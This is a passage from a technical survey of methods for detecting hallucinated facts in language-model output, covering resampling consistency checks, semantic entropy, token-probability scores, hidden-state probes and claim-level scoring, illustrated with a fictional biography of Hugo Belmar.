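The score of 93.4 looks less impressive given that guessing scores 73.0. In a harder test, which excluded the 32 entirely invented passages, the detectors had to find only the "major inaccurate" sentences. Guessing scored 29.7, the entailment variant 45.2 and the prompt variant 53.2.

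Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the real opening paragraph from Wikipedia. The prompt variant then scored 93.6 on the main test, almost the same as before, but 65.3 on the harder one. Samples worked about as well as the Wikipedia text for separating faulty sentences from accurate ones in a set where most were faulty, but clearly worse for finding wholly invented sentences in mixed passages.

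The results so far describe a model from 2022. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tested the prompt variant with two small newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On WikiBio, where the passages were still the ones GPT-3 had written, it reached an AUC-PR of 0.92 and 0.90. On three collections of factual questions, where the newer models wrote the answers, it scored between 0.54 and 0.86. These values are hard to compare because AUC-PR depends on how many answers are wrong, but they suggest that the WikiBio result does not automatically carry over to other tasks.

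### Three patterns of disagreement, one score

Suppose a model writes a three-sentence biography of Hugo Belmar, and a program samples ten more biographies from it. The second sentence of the original says he was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. All ten samples give the same date, but seven give Ramos Mejia as the birthplace, two give Mendoza and one gives Rosario. A judge prompted as in SelfCheckGPT should find that seven samples support the sentence, so the sentence scores 0.3. If the other two sentences score 0, the detector correctly ranks this one as the most suspect.

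The samples disagree only about the place, so comparing them shows where the problem is. The sentence score loses this information because other patterns of disagreement produce the same number.

| What varies | Samples with the same date | Samples with the same place | Samples that support the whole sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the place | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Only the date | 7 | 10 | 7 | 0.3 |
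| The date in two samples, the place in another | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.3 |

Scoring the facts separately would give 0 for the date and 0.3 for the place in the first row, and the reverse in the second. The passage score of 0.1 is an average over all three sentences of the biography.

Merging facts also distorts the ranking of sentences. If a sentence states $k$ facts and each matches a given sample with probability $q$, independently of the others, the expected score is $1-q^k$. With $q = 0.9$, a sentence with one fact scores 0.1 and a sentence with five scores 0.41. The longer sentence looks more suspect than the one about Belmar's birth, even if all five of its facts are true and the samples vary only a little on each.

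The word-count variant comes closest to locating the error. It counts how often each word of the sentence occurs in the response and the samples, and the rarest word determines the score. In the first row of the table, that word would probably be "Ramos" or "Mejia", and a program could return it without extra computation. But the rarest word is not necessarily wrong. If the response uses "limner" for Belmar and every sample uses "painter", "limner" is the rarest word in its sentence even though it is correct.

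Manakul and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that one sentence can mix true and false information, and point to work that splits sentences into single facts. The same calculation applies equally well to single facts. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) score each sentence or claim by its average agreement with the sampled responses, and find that scoring claims generally works better.

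### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

SelfCheckGPT measures how well the samples support a given sentence. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced at about the same time, measures how widely the answers to a question spread. Simply counting different strings would overstate the spread, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The method therefore groups the answers by meaning first:

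1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy of these probabilities.

Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero if one outcome is certain, and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. With $p_c$ for the probability of group $c$, semantic entropy is

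$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c.$$

In the original version, $p_c$ comes from the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) added a simpler version that estimates $p_c$ as the share of samples in the group, so it needs only the text of the samples.

Take the question "Where was Hugo Belmar born?" and ten answers. Seven mean Ramos Mejia, whatever their wording, two mean Mendoza and one means Rosario. The group probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

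$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

If all ten answers meant the same, the entropy would be 0. Ten answers with different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. An even split between two towns gives 0.69, less than the 0.80 for groups of 7, 2 and 1, because entropy depends on the number of groups as well as their relative sizes.

Grouping answers by meaning can greatly change the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", but only 0.33 if they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", because the first two count as one answer. The researchers checked 300 answers by hand and found that the entailment model had grouped 92.7% correctly on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

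Whether two answers have the same meaning is partly a matter of judgment. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. Although the answers did not conflict, the program put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

Semantic entropy gives one number for all the sampled answers together. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the number describes the question rather than the answer the user received. In the example, it would be 0.80 whether the user had received Ramos Mejia or Rosario.

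If the question is instead "When and where was Hugo Belmar born?" and all ten answers give the same date while the places divide 7, 2 and 1 as before, the entropy is again 0.80. The groups are the same because two answers entail each other only if both the date and the place match. The entropy would also be 0.80 if the answers agreed on the place and the dates divided 7, 2 and 1. Semantic entropy therefore cannot locate the error within a compound answer, just as SelfCheckGPT cannot locate it within a compound sentence.

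Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on sentence-length answers to questions from five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and school mathematics. With ten samples per question, it reached an average AUROC of 0.790 in predicting which answers were wrong, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the samples by meaning. The models tested, including LLaMA 2, are now several generations old.

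Later figures vary widely. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy, 0.579 for the best stand-in for SelfCheckGPT and 0.825 for its own detector, which combines 31 signals. These numbers come from the developers of a rival method, who used their own benchmark, so they are weak evidence of a general decline. Much of the variation probably comes from the kind of error in the test data, because semantic entropy can do very well on one kind and fail on another.

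### From one question to a biography

A biography answers many questions at once, which makes it awkward material for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it, but found that the new sentences often covered different topics. One might describe the subject's family and the next a career. The entropy would then reflect uncertainty about what to mention next, even if the model gave every fact consistently. They used a longer procedure instead:

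1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the preceding part of the biography in the prompt.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the score of the claim.

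In the Belmar example, this would separate the two facts in the second sentence. Suppose the three new answers about his birthplace are Ramos Mejia, Mendoza and Rosario. Together with the original claim, they form groups of 2, 1 and 1, which gives an entropy of 1.04. If the three answers about the date all match the biography, the entropy for that question is 0, so a reader would know to check the place first.

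The separation depends on good questions, and Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors. Suppose three of the six questions about the birthplace ask for the town and three ask for the country. The country answers would all be Argentina, with an entropy of 0. If each town question scored 1.04, the claim would average 0.52. Averaging across questions can therefore obscure an error within a single claim, just as averaging across sentences can obscure a bad sentence in a document.

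For the experiment, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers labelled 45 of them false by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two simpler methods. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and the other showed it the resampled answers before asking. The second method did slightly better than semantic entropy only after the researchers discarded the 20% of claims that looked most suspect.

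This test is small, with about seven claims per person, but it shows that resampling can point to a particular statement, though only in reworded form. However, it takes many answers to check even a short text. The three sentences about Belmar contain six claims, and each claim takes 18 answers, for a total of 108.

Gupta and colleagues reduce the computation needed with a detector called ConFactCheck. A tagging program marks names, numbers and similar items in each sentence, and a small model writes a question about each one. A language model answers the questions at low temperature, and another model checks whether each answer matches the original item. The detector also uses token probabilities to filter out answers given with low confidence. Because each item comes from the original text, this detector does indicate where a suspected error is.

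The unit can still be too large. In the paper's example, "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006," ConFactCheck treats the three years as one item and flags all of them, though only 2006 is wrong. For the WikiBio test, Gupta and colleagues average the item scores into a sentence score. ConFactCheck reached 0.86 and 0.85 on this test with the two newer models, somewhat below SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant.

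### Errors that every sample repeats

Suppose all ten samples name Ramos Mejia. SelfCheckGPT then scores the sentence 0, and the semantic entropy is also 0. The separate claim about the birthplace also scores 0 if its new answers agree. Splitting the text more finely does not help, because there is no disagreement at any level.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases by aiming to detect only *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw may produce a different answer. In their example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. A common misconception that a model has learned and repeats every time falls outside this definition.

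Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined these repeated errors separately. They drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and called an error *self-consistent* if every sample had the same meaning as the wrong answer at temperature 0. They tested detectors on two sets of equal size, each mixing correct answers with one type of error. Across four models and two question collections, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

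A value below 0.5 means the detector rates correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on this set because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers do vary between samples. Two other findings are more informative. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Detectors that do not compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, including probes on the model's hidden states, which had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86.

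A different model is more likely to disagree. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and added a probe on that model's hidden states, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.93. The probe produces one score per answer, so it improves detection but doesn't show where in the answer the error is.

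In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify errors by whether rewording the question ever produces the right answer. They use "confabulation" for an error that persists under every rewording, nearly the opposite of its meaning in the *Nature* paper, although Yarin Gal is an author of both. They tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT, and found that the detectors missed an average of 34.2% of persistent errors. When the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", it did so for most of the questions behind these errors, and the detectors missed an average of 50.4% of those that remained. Miss rates differed widely between detectors. A persistent error can also be a different wrong answer each time, so some of these errors may still produce disagreement.

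Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which affects how well resampling exposes their errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems that a model got wrong in more than half of its samples fell from 37% to 14% on average. Users of such a model therefore see fewer errors, but resampling is less likely to expose those that remain.

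In long texts, an error can also make later errors look consistent. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) applied semantic entropy to single claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. These follow-up errors were nearly four times as common as first errors.

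According to Chakrabarti, the model continues from its own false statement as if it were true, with little uncertainty. If a biography has already placed Belmar's birth in Ramos Mejia, the model may invent a school and a first exhibition there, and name the same ones in every sample. A detector might then flag the birthplace but miss the school and the exhibition, so a reader who corrected only the birthplace would leave two errors in the text.

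## Reading the model's own token probabilities: the HalluEntity experiment

Checking an answer by resampling requires generating many more answers. Using the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its original answer takes less computation. Researchers often average these probabilities over a sentence to get an uncertainty score, as Manakul and colleagues did with GPT-3's probabilities. The average hides which tokens were uncertain, but the individual probabilities are still available, so looking for the least probable tokens might locate an error.

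Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HalluEntity*. The paper is the published version of *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, the source of the sentence about Ramos Mejia.

### How 157 biographies became 18,785 labelled entities

The researchers used biographies that ChatGPT had written for FActScore, an earlier test that splits text into short facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. They dropped cases where ChatGPT had refused to answer, which left 157 biographies. They treated supported facts as true and all others as false, including the 8.3% that FActScore labels irrelevant.

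They then mapped the facts back to the original words. When two facts differed in only one part, they gave that part the label of its fact, as with the date and the place in the Ramos Mejia sentence. They labeled words that the facts shared, such as "was born", as true, along with neutral words such as "he" and "in". If a false fact had no close counterpart, they labeled its most informative entity false and the remaining words true.

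The biographies contained 18,785 entities, about 120 each, and 15% of the entities were hallucinated. Every word belongs to some entity, so the total includes "he", "is" and "in".

The labels have two weaknesses. A true detail counts as false if it is missing from the subject's Wikipedia page. And when a sentence wrongly connects two real things, the last rule assigns the error to one of them, somewhat arbitrarily.

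### Five scores for a token

Write $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ for the probability of token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it. The *likelihood* score is

$$-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

which is 0 for a token the model was certain of and grows as the token becomes less probable. The *entropy* score uses the probabilities of all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary $V$:

$$-\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

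Like semantic entropy, it is the same whichever option the model chose, but it doesn't group continuations by meaning.

The other three scores adjust these two:

- *Claim-Conditioned Probability* (CCP) looks at the ten most probable tokens for each position. An entailment model sorts them into those that keep the meaning of the original and those that contradict it, and the score is high if the contradicting ones hold most of the probability. Hesitation between "film" and "movie" therefore counts for little.
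- *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (SAR) multiplies the likelihood score by a weight for the token's importance. The weight depends on how much the meaning of the sentence changes, according to another model, when the token is removed.
- *Focus* scores only keywords, mainly names, nouns and numbers, and gives all other tokens 0. It adds likelihood and entropy, after adjusting the probabilities for how common each word is. It then adds part of the scores of earlier tokens, in proportion to the model's attention to them, so that doubt about one word carries over to words that depend on it.

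An entity's score is the average of its token scores. The comparison leaves out semantic entropy and similar methods, which produce no token scores.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but 17 other models, such as Llama 3, computed the token probabilities from the finished text. The experiment therefore measured how improbable the text was according to those models, not how uncertain ChatGPT was when writing it.

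### Results with Llama 3 8B

The table shows the results for one of the 17 models. The last three columns use the threshold that gives each score its best F1.

| Score | AUROC | Best F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

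Flagging every entity would give a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26. CCP has the same values, so no threshold gave it a better F1 than flagging everything. Likelihood and entropy did only slightly better.

An average biography has 120 entities, of which 18 are wrong. At the precision and recall in the table, likelihood would find 13 of the 18 but also flag about 61 correct entities. Focus would do better, finding 12 and wrongly flagging about 19, but most of the entities it flagged would still be correct. These figures are optimistic because Yeh and colleagues chose the thresholds using the true labels.

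Detection performance varied little with the choice or size of model. The AUROC of Focus ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 across all 17 models, and Llama 3 70B did no better than the 8B version. In biographies with less than 10% hallucinated entities, the best F1 was around 0.2 for every score. This is low partly because errors are rarer in these biographies, which reduces F1 even for a detector that flags every entity.

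### Rare names and the ends of sentences

Token probabilities do badly at this task because a token can be improbable without being wrong. Suppose a model assigns the following invented probabilities to the tokens in the sentence about Belmar's birth, leaving out punctuation.

| Entity | Token probabilities | Likelihood scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9, 1941 (true) | 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 | 2.30, 3.00, 3.51 | 2.94 |
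| Ramos Mejia (false) | 0.05, 0.90 | 3.00, 0.11 | 1.55 |

The true date looks more suspect than the false place. Hundreds of dates are possible, and a model that hasn't learned Belmar's birthday will give a low probability to any of them, including the right one. Any threshold that flags "Ramos Mejia" also flags the date.

Yeh and colleagues found the same problem in their data. Focus missed few hallucinated names but flagged many correct ones, such as "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*. Restricting the score to keywords removed false alarms on words like "is" and "to", but did not help distinguish correct names from wrong ones. SAR tended to miss hallucinated names instead. Removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" from a sentence hardly changes its measured meaning, so SAR gives each token of "Santa Cruz" a low weight and is unlikely to flag the name.

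Hallucinations were also more common later in a sentence. They made up 9% of the first six words, 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. Detection based on likelihood raises the most false alarms at the start of a sentence, where hallucinations are rarest, and misses more of them as the sentence goes on. This is because a sentence can start in many ways, which makes its opening words hard to predict, whereas later words have more context to narrow them down.

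Focus partly corrects this by carrying uncertainty from earlier words to later words that depend on them. In a sentence about the footballer Fernandinho, likelihood gave the opening words "Fernandinho began" a higher score than "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" at the end. Focus caught the later error by connecting it to the earlier words "Ukrainian club", also hallucinated. But it also produced more false alarms late in sentences, because correct words can depend on uncertain ones.

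### The first token of an error

In the invented example, "Ramos" has a probability of 0.05 and "Mejia" 0.90. The second half of the name is easy to predict from the first, although it belongs to the same error.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect on the human-marked spans in RAGTruth. They recomputed the token probabilities with the four models that had generated the responses, three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, so the results avoid HalluEntity's problem of using one model's probabilities to assess another's text. For the first token of a hallucinated span, entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, no signal had an AUROC much above 0.5.

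*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 hallucinated spans in RAGTruth with an average length of 9.4 tokens, so only about 11% of hallucinated tokens are the first in their span. Token probabilities may thus indicate where an error starts, but they give almost no indication of where it ends. Even the signal for the start is unreliable, as Snel and Oh found that its strength varied widely from one response to the next.

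Averaging over a span weakens the signal further. Scoring each entity by its highest token score instead of its average would raise "Ramos Mejia" from 1.55 to 3.00, but the true date would still score highest, at 3.51.

### The least confident word pair against the sentence average

Another option is to use the weakest spot in a response to judge the whole of it. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, score a response in four steps:

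1. Average the token probabilities within each word to get the word's confidence.
2. Average the confidences of every two neighbouring words.
3. Select the pair with the lowest average.
4. Use the negative logarithm of that average as the risk score for the response.

Using pairs reduces the influence of a single unusual word. The method needs only one response and its token probabilities, and it returns the selected pair along with the score.

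The researchers compared it with a version that averages word confidence over each sentence and uses the lowest sentence average. The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for telling wrong responses from correct ones, so guessing scores 50. The first four rows are averages over four models.

| Test data | Lowest word pair | Lowest sentence average |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.14 | 73.94 |
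| TriviaQA | 84.46 | 81.98 |
| SQuAD | 77.92 | 59.56 |
| CoQA | 76.85 | 59.24 |
| FELM (open-ended responses) | 59.55 | 58.01 |
| RAGTruth, all responses | 58.74 | 67.06 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 62.41 | 53.70 |
| RAGTruth, summarisation | 50.26 | 53.95 |
| RAGTruth, text from data tables | 48.73 | 60.42 |

The word pair scores higher on all four question-answering collections and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. It scores lower on RAGTruth overall, 58.74 against 67.06, and does no better than guessing on summaries and on text written from data.

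Length is a likely reason, because the lowest pair score, like the lowest sentence score, raises more false alarms in longer texts. Qiao and colleagues found such an effect within their question-answering data. With the threshold set to catch 80% of wrong answers, the method flagged 30% of correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest.

The sentence average's lead on RAGTruth probably also overstates how well it detects errors. Its overall score of 67.06 is higher than its score on any of the three tasks, which suggests that part of the overall score comes from differences between the tasks. Errors appear to be far more common in the text written from data than in the other responses, so a method that scored that kind of text higher would do well on the combined data, even if it could not tell which responses within a task contained errors.

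A local score can therefore work well for short answers, where the lowest-scoring part is often the answer itself. In long responses, the lowest score is partly a result of length, because more words give more chances for a low score. A threshold that suits short answers will therefore flag too many long ones. A five-word window did better than a two-word window on RAGTruth, but widening the window made the results on question answering worse.

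The verdict can also be correct when the selected words are not wrong. With the invented probabilities above, the lowest pair in Belmar's biography would probably be "9, 1941", with an average of 0.04. The method would rightly flag the biography but point to a date that is correct.

Qiao and colleagues also tested whether the selected pair matched the location of the error. In 411 RAGTruth responses with errors, the pair overlapped a human-marked span only 14% of the time. The span counts above imply that about 5% of all tokens in RAGTruth are hallucinated, or very roughly 12% of those in responses with an error, so choosing a pair at random might do almost as well.

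The method can work when the model assigns low probability to the erroneous words. In a false statement that France had opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, it selected "opposed Indian". It failed on instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs in an oven, which were not in the source but which the model wrote with high confidence. With the threshold set to flag 10% of correct responses, the method caught 9.4% of all such confident errors, no better than chance.

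### Probes that read hidden states

Yeh and colleagues suggest looking beyond token probabilities, for example by training probes, or small classifiers, on the model's hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b),$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A program could apply this formula to every token. Many probes still give one score per answer because their developers have only one label per answer and train the probe on a single hidden state.

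In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) predicted semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, so that the detector needs no additional samples in use. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict that label from one hidden state, either at the last token of the question or at the end of the answer. The probe was less accurate than resampling, but did better on new tasks than probes trained on whether answers were correct. A probe applied to the last token of the question produces its score before the answer exists, so the score cannot refer to any particular word in the answer.

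To train a probe that locates errors, researchers need labels for individual tokens. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label the names, dates and citations in long responses. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, this labelling caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities, so the training labels are fairly noisy.

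Labels for whole entities are sometimes still too coarse. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained the probe partly on the highest token score in each entity, so that one high score is enough for a hallucinated entity, while every token of a correct entity must score low.

On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised its AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold that flagged 10% of correct entities, this improved probe found 72% of the hallucinated ones. In a response with 50 entities, 10 of them wrong, that would mean about 7 correct flags and 4 false alarms. These results look much better than those on HalluEntity, but the texts and labels differ. The test also scored only entities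 that Claude had already marked, so the probe did not have to find their boundaries.

Finding the boundaries of hallucinated spans is harder. *External Observers May See More Clearly* trained probes to mark the first token of each span. In answers from SmolLM2, a small model, only 265 of 10,985 test tokens began a span. The most elaborate probe had an AUROC of 0.895 but found only 23% of these starting points, with a precision of 0.54, which means about 61 correct flags, 52 false alarms and 204 misses. AUROC can be high despite these results because the other tokens are so numerous that flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. Probes on another model that read the same text sometimes did better, but the experiments used small models and a single training run for each result.

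A probe can also use source documents when the system has them. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) has a model read an answer twice, with and without the retrieved documents, and compares the hidden states at each token. The hidden states should change more for tokens that the documents support. The method then smooths the token scores, since hallucinated tokens tend to come in runs. It beat five other methods at token level on both test collections. One collection has labels only for sentences, so the researchers marked every token in a faulty sentence as hallucinated. Results on that collection therefore cannot show whether the method finds the error within a sentence.

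CORTEX judges a whole answer by its highest token score, but smooths the scores much less than when it marks individual tokens. Apparently, finding an error and judging the whole response work best with different token scores.

Other researchers replace the linear probe with a larger model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small neural network to capture patterns that a linear probe misses. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains separate detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which take the text as input instead of another model's hidden states. On mathematical solutions with errors, these detectors reached a token-level F1 of 0.60 to 0.69, while the smallest model scored no more than 0.10 before training.

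Some errors contain no wrong token. Suppose a biography says that Belmar taught a certain painter, when the painter taught Belmar. Both names are correct, but the relation between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues call this the core limitation of looking for hallucinated entities. Their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase in such cases, which catches the error but locates it less exactly.

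## Sentences compared with single claims: the CVS Health study

A list of claims can capture an error that no single word contains, such as the reversed relation between Belmar and the other painter. Claims are also short enough to compare with a source or with resampled answers. In February 2026, researchers at CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company, tested how much a detector gains by scoring claims instead of sentences, using both methods on the same responses.

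### Claim decomposition since FActScore

Researchers call the splitting step *claim decomposition*. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it to measure the accuracy of long texts that mix true and false information. They call each claim an "atomic fact". For a response $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$ such as Wikipedia, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[C \text{ supports } a],$$

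where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts it answers.

Evaluators who graded whole sentences had no good way to grade one that was only partly right. Some used a label for partial support, like the middle label in the WikiBio data, but people disagree about when it applies. Others failed any sentence with an unsupported detail. In an example from Min and colleagues, two texts both score 0 under this stricter rule, although the source supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10% in the other.

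Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, split the biographies into facts, and annotators revised the split. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia. The whole process cost about $4 per biography. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Most importantly here, sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

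Min and colleagues state three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats them. The assumption of equal importance is hard to defend outside a benchmark, since it means a wrong dose in a medical answer counts no more than a wrong middle name. The score also ignores what a response leaves out, so a model can raise it by stating fewer facts.

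### Split, score, aggregate

Bouchard and colleagues, the CVS Health researchers, did not give their detectors a source to consult. Like SelfCheckGPT, the detectors compare a response with other answers to the same prompt, in three stages:

1. Split the response into sentences or claims. Ordinary text-processing software finds the sentences, while a language model writes the claims.
2. Give each sentence or claim a confidence score.
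3. Combine these scores into one score for the response, normally by averaging them.

The location is available after the second stage and disappears in the third.

The simplest scoring method for claims is *claim-response entailment*. For a claim $s$ and sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s),$$

where $p_e(y_j, s)$ is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that sample $y_j$ entails the claim. Here a low score is the warning. The sentence version uses the same formula with a whole sentence as $s$. With the ten sampled Belmar biographies from the earlier example, a perfect entailment model would score the date 1.0, the place 0.7 and the sentence that contains both 0.7.

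This formula lowers a claim's score when a sample never mentions the subject. Two alternatives penalize such omissions less. One uses the probability that the sample does not contradict the claim, and the other drops the neutral class, as SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant does. Plain entailment beat both in every claim-level test. This suggests that a detail missing from the other samples is suspect even if none of them contradicts it, though the formula must also lower the scores of some true but obscure details.

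The study also tested more elaborate methods. A graph-based method collects all the distinct claims from the samples, links each claim to the samples that entail it, and scores claims by how central they are in the resulting network. A question-based method turns each unit into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently, much like the long version of semantic entropy. For sentences, the study also tested a method that looks for the most similar sentence in each sample.

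The prompts came from two datasets, one asking for 500 biographies and the other asking 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Bouchard and colleagues built the second dataset from the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, so the results may not hold for obscure ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote one response and ten further samples for every prompt. All five models have since been superseded.

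Gemini 2.5 Flash also split the responses into claims and graded both claims and sentences against Wikipedia. Because a model might favour its own text, the researchers had GPT-4o grade a sample again. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and on 82% to 85% of sentences. In RAGTruth, annotators agreed less often about the smaller unit, but they had to decide where each faulty span began and ended. The graders here received claims that a model had already written out, which probably made their task easier. The splitting seems to have worked well. In a manual check of 410 claims, one misstated the response and 13 were unclear without their context, while the lists of claims left out three facts.

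### Detection by claim and by sentence

The table gives the results for the biographies. The AUROC columns show the best scoring method for each unit.

| Model | Claims correct | Sentences correct | Best AUROC, claims | Best AUROC, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% | 0.800 | 0.678 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% | 0.759 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 34.7% | 0.783 | 0.695 |
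| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% | 0.727 | 0.652 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 41.1% | 0.794 | 0.716 |

On the science and geography questions, the best AUROC was 0.67 to 0.72 for claims and 0.57 to 0.67 for sentences. Claims scored higher than sentences in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by 0.05 to 0.12. The highest AUROC for sentences in the study was 0.716. Claim-response entailment was always the best claim method or within 0.01 of the best, so the graph-based method's extra work improved the results very little.

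One AUROC measures how well a detector ranks wrong claims below correct ones, and the other measures the same for sentences, so comparing them does not quite show how much better a claim detector locates errors. A more direct test would give every claim the score of its sentence, then measure how well those scores rank the claims. Two claims from the same sentence would always tie, so the scores could never show which of them was wrong. They might still rank claims fairly well overall if most errors came in sentences whose claims were all wrong.

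An AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 is also modest for flagging individual claims. In one part of the study, the researchers tuned the threshold to get the best F1 for identifying correct claims in Llama 4's responses. On the science and geography questions, claim-response entailment reached an F1 of 0.844. Accepting every claim would have given about 0.847, since 73.4% were correct. On the biographies, the tuned threshold did a little better than accepting every claim, 0.840 against 0.814. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking claims than for sorting them into right and wrong.

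Averaging the claim scores also gave a better estimate of a whole response's accuracy than the sentence methods did. For the biographies, the correlation between the score and the response's average grade ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across the five models with each model's best claim method, and from 0.49 to 0.57 with its best sentence method. A simple similarity measure that compared whole responses without splitting them reached 0.54 to 0.67, beating the best sentence method for every model.

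The advantage was less consistent on the other dataset. The best claim method still beat the best sentence method for every model, but claim-response entailment had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.50 with the accuracy of whole responses, even though it ranked individual claims reliably.

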